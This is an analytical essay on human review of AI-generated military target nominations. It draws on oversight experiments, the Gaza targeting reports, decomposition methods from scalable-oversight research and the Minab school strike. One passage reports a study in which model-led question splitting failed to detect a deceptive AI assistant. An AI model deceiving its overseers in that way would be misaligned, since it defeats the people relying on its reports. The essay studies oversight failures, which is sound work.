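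Doing research made participants more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones, even in a group that earned a $15 bonus for nearly every correct answer. Recchia and colleagues suspect that whenever participants found support for any of the AI's claims, they became more confident in its conclusion. An approver could easily do the same with the warehouse after confirming that the address is correct, the trucks arrived on Tuesday, and the building has a loading dock. None of these checks distinguishes missile parts from tractor parts.

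The reviewers moved less towards the AI's answer when it was wrong than when it was right, but the difference was too small to lift their score above the AI's own. Ten other people did the research without seeing any AI answer and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen the AI's answers. These results show that some people could find the answers in the time available, but they don't prove that seeing the AI's answer first does harm, because the group was very small and two others in it did little better than chance.

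An earlier experiment on scalable oversight was more encouraging, because people and a model together did better than either alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and concluded that people had probably done well on the factual questions by answering those they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. An approver could likewise benefit from knowing something the software does not, such as that a charity took over the warehouse last month. If the approver has only the software's evidence, there is little reason to expect the two together to do better than the software alone.

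### Twenty seconds or five hours

The reports from Gaza describe reviewers who had less time than any of these freelancers and, in some cases, almost nothing to check. According to an extract from +972's Lavender investigation in Longreads (2024), the army did not require officers to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had picked a name. The source who spoke of 20 seconds per target said that time was spent making sure the target was male.

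That figure is one person's account of their own practice. The Israeli military replied, according to The Conversation, that analysts must examine each target independently and verify that it meets the legal definitions. The same article quotes an Israeli intelligence official who told Middle East Eye that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all". Both statements could be accurate if the workload kept analysts from following the rules the military described.

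Kahn and colleagues say that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong. They think Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had decided to accept. They rely on a December 2024 Washington Post investigation, reprinted in the NZ Herald, but it only partly supports them.

The Post reports much longer review times, with analysts taking from three minutes to five hours to vet recommendations from Gospel and Lavender. The two accounts need not conflict, because the 20 seconds may refer to a later step, when an officer took a last look before authorising the strike. The Post's sources also confirmed the most troubling part of +972's account. One said that at certain times the only corroboration required was that the target was a man.

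The dispute over how many seconds reviewers spent matters less than what they had to confirm before approving a nomination, since an officer could spend five hours on one and learn little, or reject an obvious mistake in 20 seconds. The two investigations largely agree on what reviewers had to confirm, but their sources were mostly anonymous, and neither establishes how often the weakest checks took place.

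The Israeli military rejects the conclusion that its tools endanger civilians. It told the Post that the tools had, if anything, reduced collateral damage and made the human-led process more accurate. An intelligence official said that an officer must sign off on every recommendation.

### When nominations outrun the reviewers

Aviv Kohavi, the retired Israeli chief of staff, said that analysts could produce about 50 new targets in Gaza a year before Gospel and had 100 a day with it. Yossi Sariel, who later commanded the signals intelligence unit that championed these tools, had written that AI could "blast open" the "human bottleneck" in producing targets, though part of that bottleneck was people checking the targets.

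The arithmetic of the problem is simple. If *m* reviewers work in parallel for a period *T* and have to get through *N* targets, the average time for each target is

$$t=\frac{mT}{N}$$

The average review time is total reviewer-hours divided by the number of targets. Georgia Tech (2026) cites a Washington Post figure of about 1,000 strikes on the first day of the Iran war. That leaves 86 seconds per strike only if a single line of review handles them all. Ten lines would allow about 14 minutes each, and a hundred would allow nearly two and a half hours.

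The same formula gives the staff needed for a check of a given length. Here it is for 1,000 targets in a day, using the review times reported from Gaza and an hour for comparison:

| Time spent on each target | Total reviewing time | Reviewers needed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 1 |
| 3 minutes | 50 hours | 3 |
| 1 hour | 1,000 hours | 42 |
| 5 hours | 5,000 hours | 209 |

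Each position in the last column needs several people to cover a full day, and more if two officers must look at every target. A large military could still manage an hour per target, particularly for a list it had prepared in advance. Careful review therefore remains possible at high speed, but it takes more staff, while the software is meant to reduce staff. Kahn and colleagues note that a US Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000. Not all of those 2,000 were checking targets, but a smaller cell has fewer people who might notice that something is wrong.

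A force with more nominations than its reviewers can handle can add reviewers, let the queue grow, discard nominations unread, or require less of each check. The Post's sources say Israel chose the last option. Before the war, analysts had to confirm a target with at least two independent sources and keep the information up to date, and a senior officer and a military lawyer then validated it. For people Lavender had flagged, the rule was two pieces of intelligence from human sources, which the military cut to one at the start of the war. One soldier said that poorly trained troops sometimes attacked people without corroborating Lavender's prediction at all.

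Another source thought that halving the work was acceptable in wartime, and objected only that people then sometimes skipped all of it. The distinction is fair, since commanders may have good reasons to accept weaker evidence when delay would lead to deaths. But requiring two sources of evidence mattered most when the first was wrong, and a force that drops this rule cannot tell from the approvals alone how many such cases it has let through.

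Fortune (2024) quotes one of +972's sources as saying that target generation "goes crazy" once it becomes automatic, but adds that people decide how much oversight there is. Jon Lindsay, a former US naval intelligence officer writing for Georgia Tech, argues that Israel's lax rules of engagement probably did more to raise civilian deaths in Gaza than automation bias did. The reported changes partly support him, because someone with authority had to lower the requirement from two sources to one. The software still contributed, because the old requirement would have been much easier to keep without thousands of extra nominations.

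### Why the experiments and the field reports can both be right

The experimenters measured how individuals react to a recommendation, whereas most of the reports from Gaza are about what the organisation required reviewers to do. A sceptical officer ordered to confirm only that a target is male can follow those orders and still approve nearly everything. Kahn and colleagues make the same distinction, placing the fault with senior officers if they wrote standing procedures that require personnel to trust an algorithm more than it deserves. This can happen without any operator being biased.

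Reviewers in the experiments also knew when a recommendation came from a machine. In Israel, according to the Post's sources, reports to senior commanders did not indicate whether a recommendation came from an algorithm or human sources. "Everything was treated as the same," one former official said. Commanders who did not know an algorithm was involved could hardly show aversion to it. An individual analyst could click through to the underlying information, but a commander would have had no particular reason to be suspicious.

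The advice in these experiments was also wrong more often than a fielded system's presumably would be. It was wrong about half the time in the West Point experiment, and GPT-4 was wrong on a quarter of the freelancers' questions. Kahn and colleagues cite a review of earlier studies which found that people miss more of a machine's errors when it is consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varies. After 200 nominations that all seemed fine, an officer has less reason to look hard at the next one and less practice at finding mistakes. No participant in these experiments reviewed anything close to that many recommendations in a row.

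Participants also faced no penalty for refusing. Cadets earned a little course credit for completing the survey, and no commander was waiting for more aircraft. One commenter on Schneier's post wondered whether the Israeli personnel behaved more cautiously because researchers were watching. In a war, the pressure is usually to approve, because an officer who rejects too many targets has to explain why but may never hear about a wrong approval.

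Pressure does not always make people defer to the machine. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner. Kahn and colleagues say that the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, and that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output. Lindsay mentions the disaster in his discussion of automation bias, but if Kahn and colleagues are right, the crew's error was closer to aversion. Stress probably strengthens whatever a crew already expects, and this crew expected an attack.

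The experiments provide the least evidence about time itself. The aircraft task used both time limits and hidden features to make rounds harder, so their effects are difficult to separate. Outside the military, most readers failed Michael and colleagues' short-story questions only when they were rushed, which shows that haste can matter a great deal when the reviewer has the evidence. Recchia and colleagues' results with freelancers show that 20 unhurried minutes can add almost nothing when people use them to look for confirmation. A minimum review time would therefore be a weak safeguard on its own. It would be more effective if reviewers had evidence that the software lacked and were told to look for what would make the nomination wrong.

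Much the same concern reached Congress in September 2026. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses had said human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. They were probably speaking at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a House hearing with witnesses from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch and three other institutions. The documents submitted for the record include +972's Lavender investigation but none of the experiments on reviewers.

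The experiments do not refute the witnesses' warning, because it does not depend on automation bias. Marijan's *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* describes the danger as judgment becoming procedural rather than reflective. An unbiased officer still adds very little if the procedure leaves them nothing to reflect on.

### Restraint when every target is lawful

Shereshevsky and Yuval Shany, both scholars of international law, argue that software that produces targets quickly can make a war far more destructive without anyone approving an unlawful strike. Even a perfect reviewer would not solve this problem.

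Shereshevsky and Shany start from the structure of international humanitarian law, which prohibits some attacks and permits others but never obliges a force to attack every lawful target. Armies have usually struck far fewer targets than the law would allow, sometimes for moral or practical reasons and sometimes because they could not find and process more. Shereshevsky and Shany call this the principle of restraint. Software removes the limit on capacity, so a force with no other reason to hold back moves closer to the legal maximum.

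The argument is theoretical, as Shereshevsky says, but Gaza offers some support for its central step. According to the Post's investigation, the Israeli military ran low on targets after the opening bombardment and turned to Gospel to keep up the pace. In an earlier war, running out of targets might have slowed the bombing whether or not anyone wanted that.

Stricter review does not restore that limit. Suppose an officer rejects half of the 100 targets that Gospel could generate in a day. In an experiment, that officer might well count as averse to algorithms, but they would still approve as many targets that day as analysts had previously produced in a year. The approver decides whether each nominated target is acceptable, and usually nobody at that stage asks whether the force should be striking so many targets.

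Blaise Misztal of the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, who supports the technology, told the Post that the faster Israel can find and destroy enemy capabilities, the shorter a war will be and the fewer people will die. That is possible where the enemy has a limited number of launchers and the strikes destroy them. The argument is less convincing where the extra targets are low-ranking fighters at home with their families, because each strike brings little military gain and may kill several civilians.

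Shereshevsky and Shany discuss changing the proportionality rule, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. For strikes that rely on decision-support systems, the law could presume an attack illegal if it is expected to cause more than a fixed number of civilian casualties, or allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Either change would give the approver a firmer rule than a general balancing test. But states would have to agree on what counts as high value, and a fixed threshold could encourage a defender to place more fighters among civilians.

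Shereshevsky also leaves open whether removing the software would help much. A military determined to strike as widely as possible might still strike as many targets as its analysts could find. That limit was about 50 new targets a year in Gaza, according to Kohavi's figures, although a military at war would presumably have assigned more analysts.

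## Breaking a target nomination into claims that can be checked

Decomposition splits a hard question into easier ones. For example, an officer who cannot tell whether a warehouse holds missile parts may still be able to check whether a photograph is recent or whether the coordinates match the map.

### How the method works

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed a training method called iterated amplification for questions too large for one person to answer. A human expert asks a helpful subquestion, one of several copies of an AI model answers it, and they repeat this a few times before the expert decides on an overall answer. The researchers then train the model to predict these overall answers.

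At first the model answers at random, so the expert is effectively working alone. The model soon learns to copy the expert's simplest answers. The expert can then use the model to help answer slightly harder questions, and the model learns from those answers too.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of comparing two designs for a city's transit system. An expert would ask which design is more useful, which costs less and what could go wrong with each. The expert would then split the question about cost into construction, maintenance and disruption. The expert can keep dividing questions until each depends on a few isolated facts, so nobody has to read all the planning documents.

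For the final answer to be right, the subquestions have to cover everything that matters, the answers to the lowest-level subquestions have to be correct, and the expert has to combine them properly. During training, iterated amplification only needs the expert and the copies of the model to do somewhat better together than one copy does alone, because the model can learn from even a 10% improvement. An approver deciding on a single strike, however, needs the answer to be right that time.

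*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) applied the same idea to judging somebody else's work, which is closer to the approver's job. Its method is called recursive reward modelling. Suppose a user wants to train a model to write fantasy novels but can't read every draft. The user first trains simpler assistants to summarise the plot, check the grammar and follow the characters, then uses their reports to score each novel. Each generation of assistants helps the user evaluate a more capable one.

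Leike and colleagues warn that the split has to be exhaustive, because a model can go wrong in any respect that nobody evaluates. They also leave open whether small mistakes by the assistants grow into larger ones at higher levels of the evaluation.

The method depends on answers being easier to judge than to produce. Leike and colleagues admit that this can fail for yes-or-no questions, since checking a bare "yes" can take as much work as finding the answer. Judging becomes easier again if the user also demands an explanation. Whether to strike a building is a yes-or-no question, so the approver needs the reasons behind the nomination, because a name and a score alone cannot be broken into claims to check.

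### What the experiments have found

Christiano and colleagues tested their method on five artificial computing problems, such as finding the shortest route through a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a problem, whereas the other model needed tens of millions of solved problems. But a hand-written program split the problems instead of a person, and the most basic questions always received correct answers. The researchers acknowledge that the results don't show whether people can split real problems.

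Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing that in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini divided each question into about nine parts on average, answered them and gave its confidence in each answer. People with no special expertise then supplied their own answers to the parts where its confidence was below 80%, about a fifth of the total, and the model combined everything into one answer. The researchers tried this only on questions where the model's confidence had been lowest.

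Accuracy rose by 25 percentage points on questions about long stories, 18 points on a very hard academic exam and 10 points on questions that required a web search. It fell by almost 42 points on graduate-level science questions. The eight datasets had only 122 test questions in total, so each figure is based on a small number of questions.

The gain on the stories is also weak evidence for human checking, because the model passed only 0.5% of those parts to people. Across all 952 test questions, splitting raised accuracy from the model's own 68.9% to at most 69.2%, a difference too small for a study of this size to establish.

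The failure most relevant to targeting came on three datasets for judging whether an AI assistant was behaving suspiciously. Splitting the question into subquestions did not improve results on any of them. For a conversation about gardening, the model produced subquestions about the gardening advice but none about whether the assistant was deceiving the user. Its confidence on this kind of question was also about as high for wrong answers as for right ones. A targeting system that sent an officer only the claims it had low confidence in could therefore leave out the claims on which an enemy had fooled it.

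Checking seems to work better when someone has already written down the right criteria. *QUEST* (2026) describes programs that grade an AI's research answers against a tree of such criteria. The programs agreed with human graders on 108 of 110 judgments, but in both disagreements they accepted a wrong answer, which is the worse mistake in targeting. Overman and Bayati (2026) note in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* that existing oversight methods typically come with empirical results rather than formal guarantees. An armed force that wanted to break target nominations into checkable claims would have to measure how well this works.

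### The warehouse, claim by claim

Suppose analysts nominate the warehouse with a short summary. It stores missile parts for an enemy rocket brigade, the brigade still uses it, and nobody else is inside at night. They attach a satellite image, an excerpt from a phone call and a set of coordinates. The approver could divide the nomination like this:

| Claim | What the approver can check | Where the check stops |
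|---|---|---|
| The building stores missile parts | The image shows trucks at a loading dock | Nobody has photographed the inside |
| The rocket brigade uses it | In a translated excerpt, a supply officer calling from "the site" mentions parts | Another agency holds the recording, the voice match that identifies the officer, and the phone's location data |
| The brigade still uses it | The image is nine days old and the call sixteen | Nobody has collected anything newer |
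| The coordinates mark this building | The outline in the folder fits the building on the map and in the image | The approver can settle this |
| Nobody else is inside at night | The folder lists six hours of drone video over two nights | The approver has no time to watch it, and it does not show people indoors |

The approver can fully check only the location. The dates show how old the evidence is, but not whether the brigade has since moved out. The claims about what the warehouse holds and who uses it are the main reasons for treating it as a target, but they depend on material that the approver can't open or that nobody has collected.

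Splitting a claim further helps only if some record could answer the smaller questions. *Did Aristotle Use a Laptop?* (2021), which describes a test made of multi-step questions, shows how an obvious split can fail. Asking first what items Aristotle used doesn't help answer the title question, because nobody has a complete list. The researchers therefore asked the people writing the steps to name the Wikipedia page where they expected to find each answer.

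Target analysts could follow the same rule. They have no record against which to check an answer to "What is in the warehouse?", but they might have one for "What did the trucks unload on the third?" They would split the claim that the brigade uses the building into several questions: whose phone it was, where the phone was, what the caller meant by "parts", and whether the caller expected someone to be listening. They may be able to answer the questions about the phone from the signals agency's files, but no file is likely to show what the caller believed.

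In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, a basic question immediately received the correct answer, whereas an approver's basic questions usually lead only to somebody's report or a model's score. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, argue that targeting platforms make this worse because their interfaces hide layers of processing and operators struggle to find out where the data came from. Unless it linked to the underlying records, a list of claims would give the approver more items to sign off without making the nomination any easier to check.

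In the 2018 experiments, the program returned a question mark instead of guessing when the answers to the subquestions were inconsistent or inconclusive. An approver who can't open the recording should likewise be able to mark the claim as unresolved, and the staff should keep that mark in the final briefing. Otherwise a claim that nobody could check may look the same on the slide as a confirmed one.

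### Five claims at 95%

Suppose each of the five claims is 95% likely to be true, and that the truth of one has no bearing on the truth of the others. The probability that all five are true is

$$0.95^5 \approx 0.77$$

Multiplying the five probabilities gives about 77%, so roughly 23 in every 100 such nominations would contain at least one false claim. An approver who sees "95%" beside every line could easily take the whole nomination to be 95% certain, but that would require each claim to be about 99% likely.

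The claims may not be independent, particularly if several rest on one database. In that case, the probability that all five are true could be anywhere from 75% to 95%. It is 75% if no two claims are ever false together, because the five 5% risks then add up, and 95% if the claims are always all true or all false together.

Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods don't handle this step well. Most treat recombining the claims as straightforward, as in a logical proof where true premises guarantee a true conclusion. They have no satisfactory way to combine probabilities that depend on one another, so the targeting staff would have to work out the dependence themselves.

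The calculation can still show where further checking would help. Whether anyone else is inside affects the expected civilian harm, but usually not whether the warehouse is a military objective, and leaving that claim out raises the figure from 77% to 81%. Settling the location beyond doubt then raises it to 86%. The remaining doubt is about what the building holds, who uses it and whether they still do, so an hour spent on those questions would help more than an hour spent rechecking the map.

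These numbers are accurate only if the 95% estimates are. If analysts write "95%" beside every claim out of habit, dividing the same nomination into nine claims would reduce the total to 63% even though nobody had learned anything new about the building. Accurate estimates would require knowing how often claims of each kind have turned out to be true.

### Which parts of the legal duty can software perform?

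*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Sari, 2026) divides the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target into four elements: gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the facts make the target a military objective (legal characterisation), and confirming that the target about to be attacked is the one the information describes (individuation). Sari writes about weapons that choose their own targets and treats decision-support systems separately, but the duty applies to an officer who uses either.

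Gathering information is the easiest part to delegate, and software already does much of it. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which opposes handing legal judgments to machines, accepts that machines can do some technical tasks.

Reliability is harder to delegate. Software can flag an old image or a missing source, but a high match score shows only that the image resembles what the model has learned to recognise, not whether the enemy staged the scene. Sari contrasts a weapon that homes in on hostile radar emissions with one that recognises vehicles by their appearance. The emissions put a radar in the target category. Appearance is a stand-in whose reliability depends on how well it tracks the legally relevant facts, and trucks at a loading dock are an even weaker one.

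Sari and the Red Cross disagree about legal characterisation. The Red Cross holds that people must determine whether an object is a military objective. Sari replies that the treaty doesn't reserve any of the four elements to humans, and that the technical and legal parts of verification are too mixed to separate cleanly. Sari also points out that someone launching an autonomous weapon cannot classify a specific target the weapon has not yet found.

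That last argument is persuasive for autonomous weapons, but it doesn't apply to a warehouse that analysts found weeks ago. Sari also says that if people can feasibly verify a target with more confidence than a machine can, the duty requires them to take part, other things being equal. Delay can be a reason to leave people out, but hardly for this warehouse. On either view, the officer has good reason to make this judgment personally.

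The last claim to check is individuation, that the building about to be attacked is the one the folder describes. In NATO's procedure for planned strikes, headquarters validates the target as described in the folder. Only positive identification, just before the attack, connects that description to the actual building, and Sari argues that the duty to verify the target isn't complete until then. Software can help a crew confirm that they are looking at the right warehouse. But the approver signs before this step, so the approval should not bind a crew that finds a charity's sign over the door.

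The law doesn't set a single level of certainty for a nomination. According to Sari, Norway's military manual requires that a target be more likely lawful than not, while French and Spanish doctrine calls for "reasonable certainty". A Red Cross commentary says that even slight doubt should lead the attacker to seek more information, a standard that many reject as unrealistic. If a nomination is 86% likely to be right, it would meet Norway's test, but the commentary would still have the attacker seek more information. Sari thinks it is a mistake to look for a fixed threshold, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the risk posed by a mistake. Whether the threshold is fixed or varies, the approver needs an estimate for the whole nomination, not just for each claim.

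### What splitting can miss

Proportionality can be broken into checkable claims only up to a point. Specialists can estimate how many civilians a strike might kill, and planners can estimate what destroying the missile parts would achieve. Someone still has to decide whether the expected harm is excessive for that gain, and harm and gain have no common unit. Christiano and colleagues' transit example also ends with a judgment about which risks are acceptable. They hoped the model would gradually learn such values from the expert. Sari reports near-universal agreement that proportionality is among the hardest rules to apply and that current AI cannot make the judgments it requires.

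Bowkis and colleagues make a related criticism of decomposition in general. Existing methods assume that one person can answer each part clearly and correctly, but experts may disagree about some parts however finely the question is divided. Bowkis and colleagues still think splitting a question is useful if each part is easier to judge than the whole. Counting the people in a building is easier to judge than the whole nomination. It's much less clear that the final weighing is, although better estimates should inform it.

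Specialists who each see one part of a nomination can also miss an error in how the parts fit together. Suppose the phone's location data is accurate only to within 150 metres, and another building stands 40 metres from the warehouse. The signals analyst confirms that the supply officer called from "the site", meaning somewhere within that radius. The imagery analyst confirms that the coordinates mark the warehouse, which is what "the site" means in the folder. Both analysts are right, but the officer may have called from the other building. US vetting can make this kind of mistake because each agency votes only on matters within its own discipline.

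Researchers who check text automatically face a simpler version of this problem. *How Grounded is Wikipedia?* (2025) notes that statements taken out of a document can become ambiguous because they contain references that nobody can interpret without the surrounding text. The remedy is to add the missing context to each statement. For the warehouse, that would mean replacing "the site" with "the area within 150 metres of these coordinates", which would make the gap much easier to see.

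Somebody should also read the whole folder after the specialists have finished. Christiano and colleagues concede that solving the pieces of a problem separately can be much less efficient than considering the problem as a whole. Their method partly avoids this because the trained model doesn't have to split the problem and can reach an answer in a different way. An approver who combines specialists' answers for a single decision does not get this benefit.

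The most serious limit is that whoever divides the question decides what gets asked. If the targeting software does it, it could produce a dozen accurate subquestions about trucks, roof dimensions and phone records, but none about whether the warehouse has changed hands.

One protection is a list of questions that people write in advance. *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025), a survey of ways to get better answers from language models, explains that fixed lists suit familiar processes and let designers include checks for a model's known weaknesses. They also can't adapt to unusual cases. The US target folder already works as a fixed list. Software could add questions to it, as long as it couldn't remove any.

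Leike and colleagues suggest having one AI propose the split and another look for what the split leaves out. Reviewers can also examine the split directly. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), three specialists rated how well software had broken text into claims, including whether the claims were complete and verifiable. All three agreed between 74% and 93% of the time, depending on the quality they were rating, so even experts sometimes differ over whether a split is good.

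Even splitting the nomination into every claim it contains would cover only what the nominator wrote. If the analysts never considered that a charity might have taken over the building, dividing their summary more carefully won't raise the possibility. The approver has to start from what would make the warehouse a lawful target and ask someone who knows the area what could rule it out.

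## When every check relies on the same data

If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander all work from the same target folder, each can do the job carefully and still pass on the same mistake. This is a common-cause error, in which one fault makes several checks fail together. Someone who knows the area is useful to an approver partly because their knowledge did not come from the folder.

### Why more reviewers may not help

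Suppose three reviewers examine every nomination, and each misses 10% of the wrong targets. If one reviewer's misses have nothing to do with another's, the chance that all three miss the same wrong target is

$$0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.001$$

The three together then miss only 0.1% of wrong targets. But suppose half of each reviewer's misses come from a database that all three consult. Its errors mislead all three on 5% of wrong targets, so together they miss about 5%, fifty times as many.

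Reliability engineers use the same calculation, called the beta-factor model, for backup pumps that a single fault can disable. Let *q* be the share of wrong targets that each check misses, and β the share of those misses that comes from the common source. The chance that *n* checks all miss is

$$\beta q+(1-\beta q)\left(\frac{q-\beta q}{1-\beta q}\right)^{n}$$

The first term is the chance that the shared source misleads everyone. The second is the chance that it misleads nobody but every reviewer makes a separate mistake. Adding reviewers shrinks the second term towards zero and leaves the first unchanged. With each check missing 10%, the results are:

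| Number of checks | No shared misses | A tenth of misses shared | Half of misses shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% | 5.3% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.0% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% | 5.0% |

If only a tenth of the misses are shared, three reviewers let through about eleven times as many wrong targets as you would expect from multiplying their individual miss rates.

The overlap also changes how much an approver should trust several signatures, though the signatures don't show it. Suppose one nomination in ten is wrong, and the reviewers never reject a right one. After three independent approvals, the chance that the target is wrong is about 1 in 9,000. If half the misses are shared, the chance rises to about 1 in 180.

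Checks can fail together even without a common source, because some targets are hard for every reviewer to judge. Suppose half of the wrong targets are obvious, so each reviewer misses 2% of them, and half are subtle, so each misses 18%. Each reviewer still misses 10% overall, but three reviewers working separately would all miss about 0.3% of wrong targets, nearly all of them subtle. If every target were equally difficult, they would all miss only 0.1%.

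### The school at Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, stood next to a Revolutionary Guards navy base, in a building that used to be part of the base. A Washington Post analysis of satellite images, reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), dates the wall between them to 2015 and the school's separate entrances to between mid-2015 and early 2016. The New York Times (2026) places the separation between 2013 and 2016. Its reporters also saw that the watchtowers near the building were gone, a sports field was painted on the asphalt, and the walls were now blue and pink.

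The school's exact opening date is unclear. The Post noted that the school might still have had ties to the Guards' navy, though such ties alone would not make a working school a lawful target.

The Defense Intelligence Agency still listed the building as a military target. According to people briefed on the preliminary investigation, the agency passed this outdated record to US Central Command, the headquarters running the war, where officers used it to create the coordinates for the strike. The investigators did not yet know whether the agency had newer information elsewhere. Iran's navy had not historically been one of the agency's top priorities.

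The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of a Los Angeles Times report, describes the database behind such records. The database dates from the 1980s, and staff still enter much of the data by hand. An automated replacement is years late, and in 2020 Congress's auditors pointed out long-standing deficiencies.

An analyst did notice the change and recorded it in a digital intelligence tool in 2019, but the tool was not connected to the official target database and the note never reached commanders. Reviewers looked at the building several more times, but nobody corrected the entry. In a July 2026 letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Senator Tim Kaine (2026) wrote that the school "continued to be revalidated as a legitimate military target" and asked what formal procedure an analyst has for raising such a concern.

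The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery was seven years old. That is very old for a planned strike, but age alone doesn't explain the mistake. Both newspapers' analyses date the separation to 2016 or earlier, so a photograph from about 2019 should already have shown the wall and the new entrances. A newer picture might not have prevented the mistake either, unless someone compared it with an older one or asked what the building was now used for.

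There were also warnings about the target list as a whole. Three sources told CNN that senior officers had received messages saying the intelligence behind the targets was out of date, and Common Dreams reports that these messages came shortly before the attack. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, the alerts appeared in the Pentagon's own target-development software, and for the sake of "expediency" officers ignored repeated warnings to re-verify. Central Command reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it also asked for vetting, which is optional. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that skipping vetting for the opening day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

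On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the school during lessons. Most accounts describe two missiles, though Just Security describes three strikes. The attack was the deadliest reported strike of the war, according to Frankel (2026) in *A US missile killed Iranian schoolchildren four months ago*.

Counts of the dead differ. According to Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026), the Minab prosecutor's final count is 156: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a clinic technician and an unborn child. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 killed and 95 wounded. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 teachers were killed. The prosecutor's count is the most detailed, and Airwars' total is close to it, but the two may be partly based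 on the same local reports.

### What the investigations have found

President Trump at first blamed Iran. Within two weeks, the New York Times reported the military's preliminary finding that the United States had carried out the strike by mistake, using outdated data. But as of June the military had not officially admitted harming civilians, according to Airwars, and had said publicly only that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on the base.

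In July, CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026) reported that military leaders had still not ordered the standard review of the intelligence behind the strike. One official said that Central Command had "locked down the investigation". KEYT carried another official's more innocent explanation that investigators had submitted their findings in April, but the command needed to look further because the failures went back years and through several layers. The missing review could have shown at which layers people had examined the building and at which they had only reread the entry.

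In September, a United Nations fact-finding mission rejected the idea that missiles aimed at the base had hit the school by accident, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack (Anzalone, 2026, *UN Report*). According to Crust News, the mission also judged that leaving the database out of date was worse than simple negligence, and the State Department rejected the report as not credible.

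The finding about the aim is compatible with the Times' account of a mistake. Officers chose that building because they believed it was military, and the missiles went where they were aimed. Whether the mistake was criminal is a separate question. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) made the narrower legal argument that using outdated intelligence showed a failure to take all feasible precautions.

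Bloomberg then reported in September on an unreleased internal Pentagon review. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from an openly partisan newsletter, summarises the review's findings as flawed intelligence, outdated satellite imagery, staffing cuts and overreliance on artificial intelligence. The headline overstates these findings by naming only AI, which is one of the four contributing causes listed.

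In mid-October, Bloomberg reported that the review had been nearly complete for months. Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold it until after the midterm elections on 3 November at the earliest. The reported findings therefore came from officials who had taken part in the review, and outsiders could not check them against the document.

### Which of the checks were separate?

The Minab target had passed many reviews, or at least should have. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes the usual practice for a fixed target. Military lawyers scrutinise the list and remove any target they know to be a school, and reviewers take a last look 24 to 48 hours before the strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software that compares satellite images pixel by pixel. Nobody has established that each of these steps took place for the school,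 but the information behind each is fairly clear:

| Check | What it would rely on | What could have exposed the error |
|---|---|---|
| Periodic revalidation | The existing entry | The 2019 note, in an unconnected tool |
| Central Command's review of the agency's data | The entry, plus newer imagery if the data was old | Imagery that someone examined for a change of use |
| Legal review | The description of the target | A description that mentioned a school |
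| Last look before the strike | The entry and available photographs | A comparison of old and new photographs |
| Search of public maps and business listings | Sources outside the military | The school's own listing |

The lawyer's check depends most on the entry. If the folder describes a school as a naval facility, a lawyer can apply the law correctly and still approve the strike. Only the public search starts from information the military did not write. It would probably have identified the school, since Reuters found it in Iranian business listings.

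The blogger dolos, in *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, suggests how an error could survive so many reviews. The whole compound probably had one entry in the database, with several aimpoints, one of which was the building that later became a school. Staff then kept the plan on file and reviewed it regularly. This is a plausible guess. If reviewers asked each year whether the compound was still a naval base, they could have correctly answered yes every time without checking the one building inside the old boundary that mattered.

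Adding a weak check that uses different information can catch more errors than adding another good check that uses the same information. Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of wrong targets, and half of each reviewer's misses come from errors in the database they share. Together they miss 5.3%. Adding an equally careful third reviewer who uses the same database lowers this to 5.0%. Adding a quick search of public sources instead lowers it to 1.6%, even if the search misses 30% of wrong targets, as long as it misses them for unrelated reasons.

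Public sources also contain errors, and an enemy could register a fake school on a map to protect a depot. A listing should therefore prompt a closer look, not settle the question. Someone must also act on what the check finds. The software at Minab reportedly warned that the intelligence was old, but a warning that officers can bypass to save time won't prevent mistakes when they are in a hurry.

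### What is known about AI's part

The documented errors could all have happened without AI. People maintained the old record, the 2019 note went into a tool that nobody had connected to the target database, and human reviewers kept the building on the list. The New York Times reported in March that investigators had examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame, but officials told the newspaper that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

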